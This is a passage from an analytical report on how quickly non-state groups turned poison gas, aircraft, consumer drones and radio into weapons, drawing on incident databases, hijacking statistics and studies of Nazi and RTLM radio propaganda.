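| Largest named groups | Poisons 15%, acids 14%, nerve agents and organophosphates 13% | Hydrogen cyanide 11%, chlorine 10%, butyric acid 6% |

Terrorists have mostly used, or planned to use, whatever toxic substance they could get. In the first study, common poisons and acids were the two largest named groups and together made up about 30 percent of incidents. The nerve agent group made up 13 percent, but it also includes organophosphates, a family that contains many farm pesticides.

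In the second study, the military agents sarin, mustard gas and VX together appear in about 12 percent of its chemical events. Even this figure overstates their use, because the database records the substance that a group intended to obtain, so a failed plan to make sarin counts as a sarin event. In more than a third of the events, nobody identified the chemical.

Chemical events in that database killed an average of about two people. Most attackers, so far as these figures show, had neither Aum's ambitions nor its means, and their attacks were more like ordinary poisonings than the gas attack at Ypres.

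The databases cannot date the first non-state use of a toxic chemical, because people used poison long before the chemical industry existed. They show only that politically motivated chemical attacks had begun by the 1970s. The dates for large attacks and for nerve agents are more certain.

| Date | Poison gas | Sarin |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1774, chlorine identified | 1938 |
| General availability | 1890s, chlorine in bulk | None; Aum made its own |
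| First hostile use by a state actor | 1914, tear gas; 1915, chlorine | 1980s, Iraq |
| First hostile use by a non-state actor | Unclear; by the 1970s for toxic chemicals of any kind | 1994, Matsumoto |
| First mass-casualty attack by a non-state actor | Probably 1994, Matsumoto | 1994, Matsumoto |

Governments first used chlorine as a weapon about 25 years after bulk manufacture began, but it took about a century for a non-state group to cause mass casualties with any gas. Chlorine was on sale throughout those years, and newspaper readers knew after Ypres that it could kill, so ignorance and scarcity cannot explain most of the delay. Explosives and guns probably explain more of it, since they gave attackers a simpler way to kill.

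### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The agreements of 1899 and 1925 restricted the use of gas in war but did not stop governments from making and storing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans its members from developing, producing, keeping or using chemical weapons, and requires them to make the same acts crimes for people under their jurisdiction. Members must also let international inspectors check their stocks and visit their chemical plants.

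Members originally had ten years to destroy their existing weapons. The United States, the last to finish destroying its declared stockpile, did so only in July 2023. This was still a large achievement, because it removed weapons that governments could have used at short notice and that thieves could have stolen.

The Convention could not remove the industry that had made those weapons possible. Honeyman and colleagues point out that many of the chemicals needed to make the weapons also have legitimate uses. The clearest example is chlorine, which is illegal to use as a weapon but which water companies still buy by the tanker. The Convention also could do little about household acids and farm poisons, and the number of terrorist incidents involving chemicals kept rising for years after 1997.

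Syria kept using gas after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Convention within weeks and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. International investigators later found that its forces had since dropped chlorine on several towns and used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Inspectors could destroy only what Syria declared, and Syria did not need to hide its chlorine because the chemical has many civilian uses.

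In March 2018, in the English city of Salisbury, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Both survived, but a woman in a nearby town died that July after exposure to Novichok from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Six months before the attack, Russia had announced that it had destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. Inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed its declared stockpile, but they are unlikely to find a hidden quantity as small as the one in the bottle.

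## Aeroplanes and small drones

As with poison gas, governments had aircraft for decades before any private group killed large numbers of people with them. Most groups cannot afford an aeroplane, which also needs a trained pilot and somewhere to take off. In the 2010s shops began selling small drones for a few hundred dollars, and within about three years armed groups were killing people with them. The two cases show how much the delay can shrink when a technology becomes cheap, although price was not the only thing that changed.

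### The first air raids

The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in December 1903. By 1909, manufacturers such as Louis Blériot in France were selling aeroplanes to private buyers, so 1909 is a fair date for general availability, although only rich people could afford one.

The first bombing from an aeroplane took place on 1 November 1911, eight years after the Wrights' first flight (*World's first aerial bomb is dropped over Libya*, 2024). Italy was fighting the Ottoman Empire for control of Libya, and Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti flew over a Turkish camp at Ain Zara, near Tripoli. He dropped four two-kilogram bombs by hand (Patterson, *100 Years of Air Strikes*, 2011). He had planned the attack. Geographical Imaginations' *Episodes in the history of bombing* quotes a letter in which he told his father he hoped to be the first person to do it.

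A press report of the time, which the history blog Airminded (2011) reproduces, claimed "frightful effects" on a camp of about 2,000 men. Four bombs of that size probably did little damage, and Patterson notes that the Italians were especially pleased with the effect on morale. Some raids over the next few days hit a field hospital, and newspapers abroad argued whether aerial bombing was ethical.

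Large-scale bombing followed within six years. German airships attacked British towns from January 1915, and in June 1917 a daylight raid on London by German aeroplanes killed 162 people. By 1918 the main powers were building hundreds of bombers.

### Hijackings before 1973

Private attackers were much slower to use aircraft for harm, and they generally used aircraft that belonged to someone else. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* dates the first recorded hijacking to 1931, with suspected cases as early as 1919. In October 1933 a bomb destroyed a United Airlines flight over Indiana and killed all seven people on board. Nobody found out who had planted it or why. In 1955 a man named Graham killed his mother and 43 others by putting a bomb in her luggage before she flew out of Denver. According to Crime Library, he hoped to collect an inheritance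 and $50,000 in insurance.

Before 1968, there were never more than ten hijackings a year worldwide. The first hijacking of an American aircraft was on 1 May 1961, when a hijacker diverted a flight from Miami to Cuba. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted only seven more in the United States by the end of 1967. From 1968 to 1972, there were 305 worldwide.

| Year | United States | Elsewhere | Total |
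|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 1969 | 39 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| 1970 | 25 | 49 | 74 |
| 1971 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| 1972 | 26 | 30 | 56 |
| 1973 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 1974 | 3 | 17 | 20 |

The figures for 1968 and 1969 come from *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), which sorts attempts by country of departure and includes private aircraft. The later figures come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011), which covers only airlines and sorts hijackings by where the aircraft was registered. The two counts can differ widely. For 1970, the first source lists 64 hijackings outside the United States and the second lists 49.

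Many of these hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba, and others wanted money. Most did not want to kill anyone. Most of the 305 hijackings ended without a death, and 46 people died in all. Palestinian militants hijacked planes to gain publicity and bargain for the release of prisoners, beginning with an Israeli airliner in July 1968.

Successful hijackings encouraged imitation. In November 1971 a man calling himself D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000 from an American airline, parachuted out of the aircraft and disappeared. A series of hijackings for ransom followed. Holden, whose work Dugan and colleagues summarise, estimated that each successful American hijacking for ransom led to an average of two further attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed attempts did not have this effect.

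Airlines had resisted security checks that might annoy their customers. *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013) describes how the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), looked for a screening method that most travellers would not notice. Its chief psychologist, John Dailey, studied more than seventy past hijackings and concluded that hijackers gave themselves away while checking in. Three large airlines began using a behavioural profile in October 1969, and checked for weapons only on passengers who fitted it. American hijackings stayed at about 25 a year from 1970 to 1972.

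### The screening of passengers

On 5 January 1973 American airports introduced metal detectors for passengers. A month later, the FAA required police at every checkpoint, and the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute hijackers or send them back. Hijackings of American airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to 2 in 1973.

Dugan and colleagues tested whether the new measures caused the fall. They assembled records of 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003, and analysed 826 from 1947 to 1985, the period with the fullest details. For each attempt they recorded the number of days until the next one. They then estimated the hazard, which is the rate at which the next attempt arrives given that it has not happened yet. Their model has the form

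h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁ × policies + b₂ × purpose + b₃ × context)

Here h₀ is a baseline rate, and the other terms cover the policies in force, the hijacker's purpose, and circumstances such as the year and the success of recent attempts. A coefficient b multiplies the hazard by exp(b). For flights leaving American airports, the coefficient on the measures of early 1973 was −1.598, and exp(−1.598) is about 0.20. New attempts therefore came at about a fifth of the rate the model would predict without those measures. The same calculation gives the other reductions below.

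| Hijacking attempts | Number | Change in hazard after February 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% |
| From American airports | 265 | −80% |
| From airports elsewhere | 556 | −48% |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −62% |
| Without a terrorist motive | 700 | −63% |
| With a terrorist motive | 123 | −47%, not statistically significant |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures deterred ordinary hijackers but had no significant effect on terrorists. The second conclusion is weak because the estimate, based on only 123 terrorist cases, is very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of about a sixth, so the measures may have deterred many terrorists or none. They also could not show that terrorists responded less than other hijackers. The difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance, and they acknowledge that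 it gives only weak support for that claim.

The evidence on ordinary hijackers is better, but it does not isolate the effect of metal detectors. Three measures took effect within five weeks, so the model combines them. Cuba had also made hijacking a crime in October 1970, after which the hazard of hijackings to Cuba fell by about a third. In January 1972 the FAA ordered tighter screening but let airlines choose their methods, and the hazard in the United States did not fall. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers noticed the metal detectors more than the earlier screening.

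Hijackings fell by more than 90 percent in the United States in 1973, but by only a third elsewhere. Some of the American drop might have happened anyway, since crime waves sometimes fade on their own, but the American measures probably caused most of it.

Dugan and colleagues report an earlier estimate by Landes of how many hijackings the measures prevented. He projected the pattern up to 1972 forward and estimated that 41 to 67 more hijackings would have occurred between 1973 and 1976, compared with the 11 that did. This assumes that the wave would have continued. His working paper, *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (1977), put the extra cost of screening at $194 million over the four years, or $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each hijacking deterred. Landes called that cost enormous, and it did not include the time passengers lost in queues.

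Some attackers adapted. In February 1982 a man on an Air Florida flight threatened the crew with a cigarette lighter and a plastic bottle of what smelled like gasoline, which metal detectors were unlikely to catch. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aircraft Hijackings and Other Criminal Acts Against Civil Aviation* (1983) describes several similar cases that year. Dugan and colleagues count 20 hijackings from American airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983, close to the level of 1968. Others attacked aviation in ways that passenger screening could not prevent. The agency's *Worldwide Criminal Acts Involving Civil Aviation* reports that all three attempts on scheduled American airliners in 1974 failed, but that there were 62 criminal acts against aviation worldwide that year, including sabotage and attacks on airports and airline offices, and 170 people died.

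### Bombs in luggage and the attacks of 2001

On 23 June 1985 a bomb planted in a checked suitcase by Sikh militants based in Canada destroyed an Air India flight off the coast of Ireland, killing all 329 people on board. Two earlier disasters may also count as mass-casualty attacks by non-state actors. A hijacked Malaysian airliner crashed in 1977, killing 100 people, and a bomb on a Gulf Air flight killed 112 in 1983. But no court has established who was responsible for either.

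The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988 killed 270 people, 11 of them on the ground. This report counts it as a state attack, though it often appears in lists of terrorist attacks, because a Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer in 2001 and Libya accepted responsibility in 2003.

In all of these bombings the aeroplane was the target. Altitude made a small bomb far deadlier than it would have been in a street, but the attackers did not need to own an aircraft or know how to fly one. On 11 September 2001 members of al-Qaeda used airliners as weapons. They hijacked four, flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and crashed the fourth in a field in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. The attacks killed 2,996 people, including the 19 hijackers.

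The September 11 attacks came 92 years after aeroplanes went on general sale. The attackers had to learn to fly, but they didn't have to buy airliners because they hijacked them. It also helped them that earlier hijackings had taught crews to cooperate. Dugan and colleagues note that American airlines had long told crews not to resist anyone who wanted to go to Cuba, because cooperation seemed safest for everyone on board.

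Hijackings continued at roughly 20 to 40 a year worldwide between 1973 and 2001, then became rare. Our World in Data attributes the decline to reinforced cockpit doors and tighter screening. Passengers probably behaved differently too, since they could no longer assume that a hijacker only wanted to land somewhere else.

### Armed groups and consumer drones

The first armed groups to use drones got them from governments. Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran supports, launched three against Israel in 2006, reportedly with 40 to 50 kilograms of explosives each. Israeli fighter jets intercepted all three, according to Haugstvedt's *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (2024). The US Air Force's *Miniature Menace* dates the first successful attack to mid-2013, when Hezbollah reportedly used an Iranian drone to drop two small explosives on Syrian rebels. In Haugstvedt's data, Hezbollah's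 first drone attack in Syria was in 2014.

Ready-to-fly consumer drones reached a mass market at about the same time. In 2013 the DJI Phantom, a small four-rotor model from a Chinese company, cost around $650 on Amazon. European Security & Defence (2025) reports that Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria, used commercial drones from 2013 and came to prefer the Phantom.

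Armed groups first used these drones to watch their enemies and later to attack them. According to Hammes, separatists in eastern Ukraine used small drones to set fire to four Ukrainian ammunition depots between 2015 and 2017. In October 2016, an Islamic State drone with a hidden bomb killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. This is usually considered the group's first lethal drone attack.

Islamic State then flew more than 300 drone missions to defend the city of Mosul, including about 70 in a single day. Hammes dates that day to 2017, while European Security & Defence dates it to 2016. The general in charge of American special operations said the group had enjoyed tactical superiority in the air over the city. Hammes writes that the flights almost stopped the Iraqi army from moving.

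Haugstvedt recorded 1,122 attacks with armed drones by non-state actors between 2006 and 2023, using news alerts, existing databases and social media. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed Yemeni movement, carried out 431 of them and Islamic State 257. About 91 percent took place in the Middle East and North Africa, and about half had military targets. Half of the drones reached their targets, and defenders intercepted at least 37 percent.

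Few of these attacks killed many people. Where the number of deaths is known, the average is 0.79 per attack, and two attacks account for 200 of the 494 deaths. A Houthi attack on a military compound in Marib, Yemen, in January 2020 killed 111 soldiers, and an attack on a military college in Homs, Syria, in October 2023 killed at least 89 people and wounded over 300. Without these two, the average falls to about 0.5. Haugstvedt records that the attackers also used missiles in both, so neither is a clear example of a mass-casualty attack using only drones, let alone only consumer drones.

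Haugstvedt concludes from the choice of targets that the groups he studied do not generally seek mass casualties. That is plausible for insurgents fighting an army, who make up most of his data, but it is weak evidence of what a group like Aum Shinrikyo would do with the same equipment.

### How many groups use them

Counts of groups with drones differ by a factor of more than twenty, mainly because they measure different things. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, cites a finding by Haugstvedt that 18 militant actors each carried out more than five drone attacks between 2013 and 2023. *Non-state armed groups in the sky* (2024) counts over 65 non-state actors known to possess drones. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts 469 groups in *What's driving conflict today* (2025) that had used drones in at least one attack in the previous five years. Fifty-eight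 of them did so for the first time in 2025.

Oddly, ACLED finds more groups attacking with drones than the 2024 publication finds owning them. ACLED includes gangs and local militias, which probably explains much of the gap. Its figure shows how widely drones have spread, but by Haugstvedt's count only 18 groups had used them regularly by 2023.

The newest figures suggest that more groups now have that habit. In Colombia, ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333. In West Africa, JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, made its first recorded attempt in September 2023, when it dropped two home-made bombs on a rival militia, but neither exploded. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites ACLED data showing that JNIM had carried out 187 drone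 attacks by mid-November 2026. Attacks by separatists in Mali bring the total to 235.

Drones have killed far more people in Sudan, where the army is fighting a paramilitary force, the RSF. At least 2,670 people, soldiers and civilians, died in drone attacks there in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Both sides use drones from foreign suppliers. The RSF gets its drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, so its attacks are poor evidence of what a group could do with drones from a shop.

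### Why the lag was shorter

| Date | Aeroplanes | Consumer drones |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1903 | About 2013, for cheap ready-to-fly models |
| General availability | About 1909 | About 2013 |
| First hostile use by a state actor | 1911, Italy | By 2017, Iraqi police |
| First hostile use by a non-state actor | 1931, hijacking | 2015, Ukraine, or 2016, Islamic State |
| First mass-casualty attack by a non-state actor | By 1985, Air India; possibly 1977 | None clearly established |

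Non-state actors first hijacked an aeroplane 22 years after aeroplanes became generally available, and first killed someone by attacking one after 24 years. They first killed someone with a consumer drone about three years after consumer drones became generally available.

Price explains part of the difference. A group that loses a $650 drone can buy another, so it can afford to experiment and fail, as JNIM did at first. But some groups had the money for aircraft much earlier. Aum Shinrikyo bought a Russian military helicopter in the 1990s and never attacked anyone with it.

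Skill was at least as important. A pilot needs months of training, and a mistake can be fatal. Hobbyists had flown radio-controlled aircraft for decades, but that took practice too. The new drones used satellite positioning and electronic stabilisers to hover almost unaided, and their cameras showed the operator what was below. They fitted in a bag and needed no runway. Hammes lists the qualities that Audrey Kurth Cronin thinks armed groups look for in a weapon, such as being cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and easy to hide, all of which consumer drones have and aeroplanes lack.

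Islamic State also had unusual means and motive to move quickly. It held cities, ran workshops, already knew how to make explosives and was fighting armies that had complete control of the air. CREST argues that terrorists usually adopt a technology late, once others have shown that it works, and that only a few are pioneers. Islamic State was one of those pioneers and took three years, while JNIM took ten years from the same starting date.

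As with chlorine, who first used drones as weapons depends on the starting date. The United States was firing missiles from drones in 2001, fifteen years before Islamic State's first lethal drone attack. A government therefore came first if all drones count as one technology, but armed groups seem to have come first if cheap consumer models count separately.

### How states copied the method

Governments took up cheap armed drones soon after Islamic State showed what they could do. By early 2017 Iraqi police in Mosul were dropping grenades from small drones. *A Flying Reign of Terror* (Haugstvedt, 2023) describes a cycle in which armed groups and states learn from each other. Its main example of states learning from armed groups is Ukraine, where both sides adopted consumer-style drones after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. For an army short of artillery shells and aircraft, a drone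 costing a few hundred dollars was a useful substitute.

The war in Ukraine involved drones on a far larger scale than any armed group had managed. Islamic State made about 70 drone flights on its busiest day at Mosul, while Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024. Many were first-person-view models, which the operator steers into the target using the drone's camera. Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026) reports that civilian casualties from short-range drones in Ukraine more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

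The improved methods then spread back to armed groups. A spokesman for the Malian separatists told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had given the group a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. About ten months later, in July 2024, its new drone unit attacked Malian troops and their Russian allies. Goxho (2026) also reports that Ukrainian specialists have trained the group. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region.

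## Radio

Ordinary radio signals injure no one, but people have used them to mislead enemies, stir up listeners and direct armed men. Operators also use radio to steer consumer drones that drop grenades, though nobody would call those grenades radio weapons. An army's first dynamite bomb is fairly easy to date, but the date of the first hostile use of radio depends on what counts as hostile, because much of this use looks like normal communication.

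### From Marconi to Jutland

Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian inventor working in Britain, applied for his patent on wireless telegraphy in June 1896. By about 1900 his company was supplying sets to ships, and amateurs soon built their own. Regular broadcasts for households began around 1920. Radio therefore became generally available at two different times, around 1900 for people who wanted to send messages and around 1920 for the mass audience that propaganda needs.

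Marconi said that careful tuning protected his signals from interference. In June 1903 the physicist John Ambrose Fleming tried to demonstrate the system at the Royal Institution in London, with Marconi sending from Cornwall. Before the official message arrived, the receiver repeatedly spelled out "rats", then a rhyme that accused Marconi of having "diddled the public". Nevil Maskelyne, a stage magician and wireless experimenter who had worked for a rival cable company, had sent both. Fleming complained of hooliganism, and Maskelyne replied that he had exposed a false claim about security. He embarrassed Marconi but did not injure, coerce, rob or deceive anyone, so his stunt does not meet the definition of a hostile use.

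Navies were using radio in battle by April 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, when Japanese cruisers shelled the Russian base at Port Arthur while a smaller ship with a better view radioed corrections to their aim. Russian operators heard the signals and jammed them. Each side also listened to the other's messages. In May 1905 a Japanese scout ship reported the position of the Russian fleet by radio, and Japan destroyed most of that fleet at Tsushima. By August 1914 European armies and navies used radio widely, but not always carefully. At Tannenberg, German commanders read Russian orders that operators had sent uncoded.

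In all of these cases, radio helped to find the target or aim the guns that killed people. The use of radio for deception came a little later. Before the battle of Jutland in 1916, the German fleet transferred its flagship's call sign to a station on shore, and the British Admiralty told its own commander that the flagship was still in port.

Swindlers took up broadcasting almost as soon as households had receivers. In 1923 John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor with a diploma from a disreputable college, opened a radio station and used it to promote goat-gland transplants as a cure for impotence. He made a fortune, and some of his patients died.

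### German radio before and after 1933

Governments had larger aims than Brinkley, and it is much harder to tell whether they achieved them. Places with good radio reception differ from places without it in wealth, size and politics, and any of these could explain why people there voted or behaved differently.

Germany offers an unusual way round this problem because control of its radio changed hands between elections. The Weimar government broadcast political news favourable to itself. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations campaigned for the Nazis for the five weeks until the election of 5 March. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared areas with better and worse access to radio in both periods. They measured access partly by predicted signal strength, and used local radio subscription figures to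 check how strong a signal had to be before more people listened.

While the Weimar government controlled the news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio. In the 1933 campaign, after the broadcasts had changed, it grew faster in those areas. A fixed difference between the areas, such as wealth, could explain one of these results but could not easily explain both. The 1933 result is less certain because Nazi stormtroopers were attacking opponents during that campaign. If they were more active where the signal was strong, their violence would account for some of the effect that Adena and colleagues credit to radio.

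Radio's effects after the Nazis took power are a better measure of hostile use than votes, because the Weimar government was also trying to win votes by radio. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, summarises Adena and colleagues' findings on antisemitic propaganda. Radio led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and to write antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* in areas with a long history of antisemitism, but it had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been weak. The broadcasts seem to have encouraged people who already held these views and put off many who did not.

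### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

In Rwanda, broadcasters openly called for killing. Extremist politicians from the country's Hutu majority launched a station called RTLM in July 1993, during a civil war against rebels from the Tutsi minority. It mixed popular music and gossip with attacks on Tutsis, and soon had more listeners than the state station, Radio Rwanda. On 6 April 1994, someone shot down the president's aircraft. Extremists seized the government, and over the next three months soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis. RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to exterminate them, and sometimes gave the names and hiding places of individuals.

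*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused. It measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted in each village. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for violence by other civilians.

RTLM had put its stronger transmitter on a mountain in the northwest, where the Hutu extremists had their political base, and a weaker one in Kigali, the capital. Simply comparing places inside and outside its range would therefore mix the effect of the broadcasts with that of local politics. Yanagizawa-Drott used engineering software to predict reception for every 90-metre square of the country, then compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, adjusting for each village's altitude, hilliness and distance from the transmitter. The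 remaining variation in reception came mostly from whether a hill stood between a village and the transmitter. This variation is close to random, and he found no significant connection between it and a village's population or its distance from a road or town.

His main equation, in simplified form, is

log(h) = β × r + commune + controls + error

Here h is the number of people prosecuted in a village and r is the share of the village with reception. Across 1,065 villages he estimated β at about 0.5. Since exp(0.5) is about 1.65, a village with full reception had roughly 65 percent more participants than a similar one with none. Few villages were at either extreme. Where reception was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between villages, participation was 12 to 13 percent higher.

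Yanagizawa-Drott repeated the analysis for Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were far less extreme, to check whether good reception of any station was associated with more prosecutions, for example because people with radios heard more about the trials. He found no significant effect. He also looked at a survey of about 2,400 households, which did not depend on the courts. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, but only if the family had lived in the village during the genocide.

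Militia violence was also higher in villages whose neighbours within ten kilometres could hear the station. Counting both effects, he attributes about 51,000 participants, a tenth of the total, to RTLM.

| | Prosecuted | Share attributed to RTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Militia violence | 77,000 | 29% |
| Violence by other civilians | 433,000 | 6.5% |
| Total | 510,000 | 9.9% |

The estimate of one tenth is the middle of a wide range. More than half of the 51,000 come from the second row, where the effect of radio is significant only at the 10 percent level. The militia figure depends mainly on the effect from neighbouring villages, and the confidence interval for that effect extends down to about a quarter of the central estimate. Yanagizawa-Drott also suggests that the station caused about 50,000 deaths, but this assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

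RTLM could have this effect without making anyone hate Tutsis. Its broadcasts told listeners that the government wanted the killing, would not punish it and would let killers keep what they looted. They also warned that Hutus who refused to join in would count as accomplices of the enemy. This threat was credible because militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed them. A man who heard this had reason to take part even if his opinion of his neighbours had not changed. Li (2004) emphasises that listening to the radio was an ordinary part of daily life in Rwanda, and argues that RTLM used this habit to serve the genocide.

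### How much RTLM mattered

Many journalists and officials have made much stronger claims for RTLM than Yanagizawa-Drott does. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, compared radio there to the voice of God. The political scientist Scott Straus tested such claims in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, several years before Yanagizawa-Drott's paper appeared. He used a 2002 survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, randomly sampled from 15 prisons. About 85 percent of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said a local official, a prominent neighbour or a group of violent men had recruited them in person.

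He also objects that RTLM apparently could not reach large parts of the country where killing took place. The places where killing began first did not match any of his four guesses about its range. The most violent surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards, when most of the victims were already dead.

The last objection is weaker than it seems because so few recordings survive. Straus had transcripts of 34 broadcasts. Only four were definitely from the first month of the genocide, and eleven were undated. The objection about timing relied on guesses because he did not know the station's true range. Yanagizawa-Drott later obtained details of the transmitters from a government agency. Danning also mentions a 2014 dissertation by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who found that killing did start earlier in communes with better coverage.

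The survey is stronger evidence, but it is compatible with a figure of one-tenth. About 15 percent of the perpetrators said that radio *had* led them to take part. They tended to have committed more violence than the others and were more likely to have led attacks. Straus notes that the most violent men may simply have liked the station. But if RTLM influenced some of them, and they then recruited others from house to house, the recruits would truthfully say that a neighbour had brought them in. Yanagizawa-Drott cites Straus's interviews to support this explanation for the effect on nearby villages.

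Straus concludes that radio had a "marginal but real" effect, mainly by strengthening local extremists and showing who held power. He kept to this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019). Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a comment on an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, questions whether the two men disagree. Straus mainly argued that broadcasts mattered only in a setting that was already violent, and an average effect across villages cannot refute that.

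Danning objects to Yanagizawa-Drott's method, pointing out that radio reception in a person's home village is a poor guide to what that person heard. Rwandans listened in bars, markets and other people's houses, and many farmed on hillsides where the signal was better than at home. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio at his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. Danning's work for an American free-speech organisation may have given him an interest in the answer, but his arguments deserve attention.

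If this was common, people in villages with poor reception heard the message too, and comparing villages would understate the station's influence. But it would also be harder to believe that a small difference in actual listening raised participation by 65 percent. Danning's point therefore makes the estimate less certain without showing that it is too high.

Danning also tested whether the radio data improved predictions. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, then used it to predict which of any two remaining villages had more participants. The model was right 64.4 percent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 percent without it. Danning concludes that something is wrong with the measure. However, such a test could easily miss a real effect that accounted for a tenth of the violence. Even the full model was wrong about more than a third of the pairs, so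 most of the variation between villages came from things it left out.

Danning also reports that in 2017 Nyseth Brehm compared whole communes and found no significant link between radio coverage and killing. Yanagizawa-Drott deliberately avoided that comparison. The north, for example, had better reception but fewer Tutsis, and the killing ended sooner there because the rebels advanced from the north. Comparing communes could therefore hide an effect that appears when neighbouring villages are compared.

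RTLM probably increased the violence, but it is very unlikely to have caused most of it. Even a small effect would have justified trying to silence the station. Dallaire asked other countries to jam its signal. The US Defense Department thought this would cost about $4 million, and American officials decided against it. Opponents cited Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech. If jamming had saved only 500 people, a hundredth of Yanagizawa-Drott's speculative figure, it would have cost $8,000 a life. But jamming would have had to start quickly, because most of the killing was over within about a month.

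### Radio as a component

RTLM's announcers sometimes sent militias to a particular address, which is closer to giving orders than to persuasion. Other armed groups have used radio to detonate bombs. On 27 August 1979 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) killed Lord Mountbatten, a cousin of the Queen, with a radio-controlled bomb on his boat. The same day it killed 18 British soldiers near Warrenpoint with two more radio-controlled bombs. The Fenians had relied on clocks, so they had to set the time of an explosion in advance. With radio, the bombers at Warrenpoint could watch from across the water and choose when to detonate.

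On 3 October 1993, American soldiers in Mogadishu tried to capture aides of the Somali warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid. His militia shot down two helicopters with rocket-propelled grenades, and 18 Americans and several hundred Somalis died in the fighting that followed. Aidid's commanders used handheld radios to call in men from around the city. The radios probably helped them gather their forces faster, but smoke from the wrecks and the sound of gunfire also drew people.

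Counting every attack in which someone used a radio as a hostile use of radio is too broad, because it would include nearly all modern warfare, including every drone strike. The same reasoning would make that warfare a hostile use of lorries. Counting only the cases in which the signal itself does the harm is too narrow, because it leaves out the Warrenpoint ambush, which depended on radio.

A better test is uplift, the extra harm that radio made possible. Warrenpoint clearly meets it, and so does RTLM if Yanagizawa-Drott's study is even roughly right. Mogadishu is doubtful. But applying the test requires knowing what would have happened without radio, and few attacks have been studied that way. For dating purposes, two lists are more practical, one for harm done through the message itself and one for attacks that radio helped people carry out.

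| Date | Harm through the message | Support for an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1896 | 1896 |
| General availability | About 1920, household receivers | About 1900, sets for ships |
| First hostile use by a state actor | By 1916, false call sign before Jutland | 1904, Port Arthur |
| First hostile use by a non-state actor | By 1923, Brinkley | By 1979, IRA |
| First mass-casualty attack by a non-state actor | None clearly established | By 2008, Mumbai |

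The last entry refers to the gunmen who killed 166 people in Mumbai in November 2008 while organisers in Pakistan directed them by phone. Private citizens founded RTLM, but it is not in that row because it was broadcasting for the government by the time of the genocide. A forecaster who used only the first list would conclude that no private group had ever killed a large number of people with radio's help. Forecasters could make the same mistake with AI, which may help people plan attacks more often than it carries them out.

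## Public cryptography and ransomware

Anyone with a receiver can listen to a radio message, so armies and navies encrypted important ones. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a long secret number, can read it. For most of the twentieth century, governments did this far better than anyone else. In 1976 and 1977, American academics published methods that made strong encryption available to everyone. Officials predicted that criminals would use it to hide their communications, and eventually many did. Criminals also began encrypting other people's files and charging for the key, which few people had predicted.

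### How public keys work

Older ciphers use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so two people who want to write to each other must first agree on a key in secret, by meeting or sending a courier. Governments could afford couriers, but a shop could not send one to every customer.

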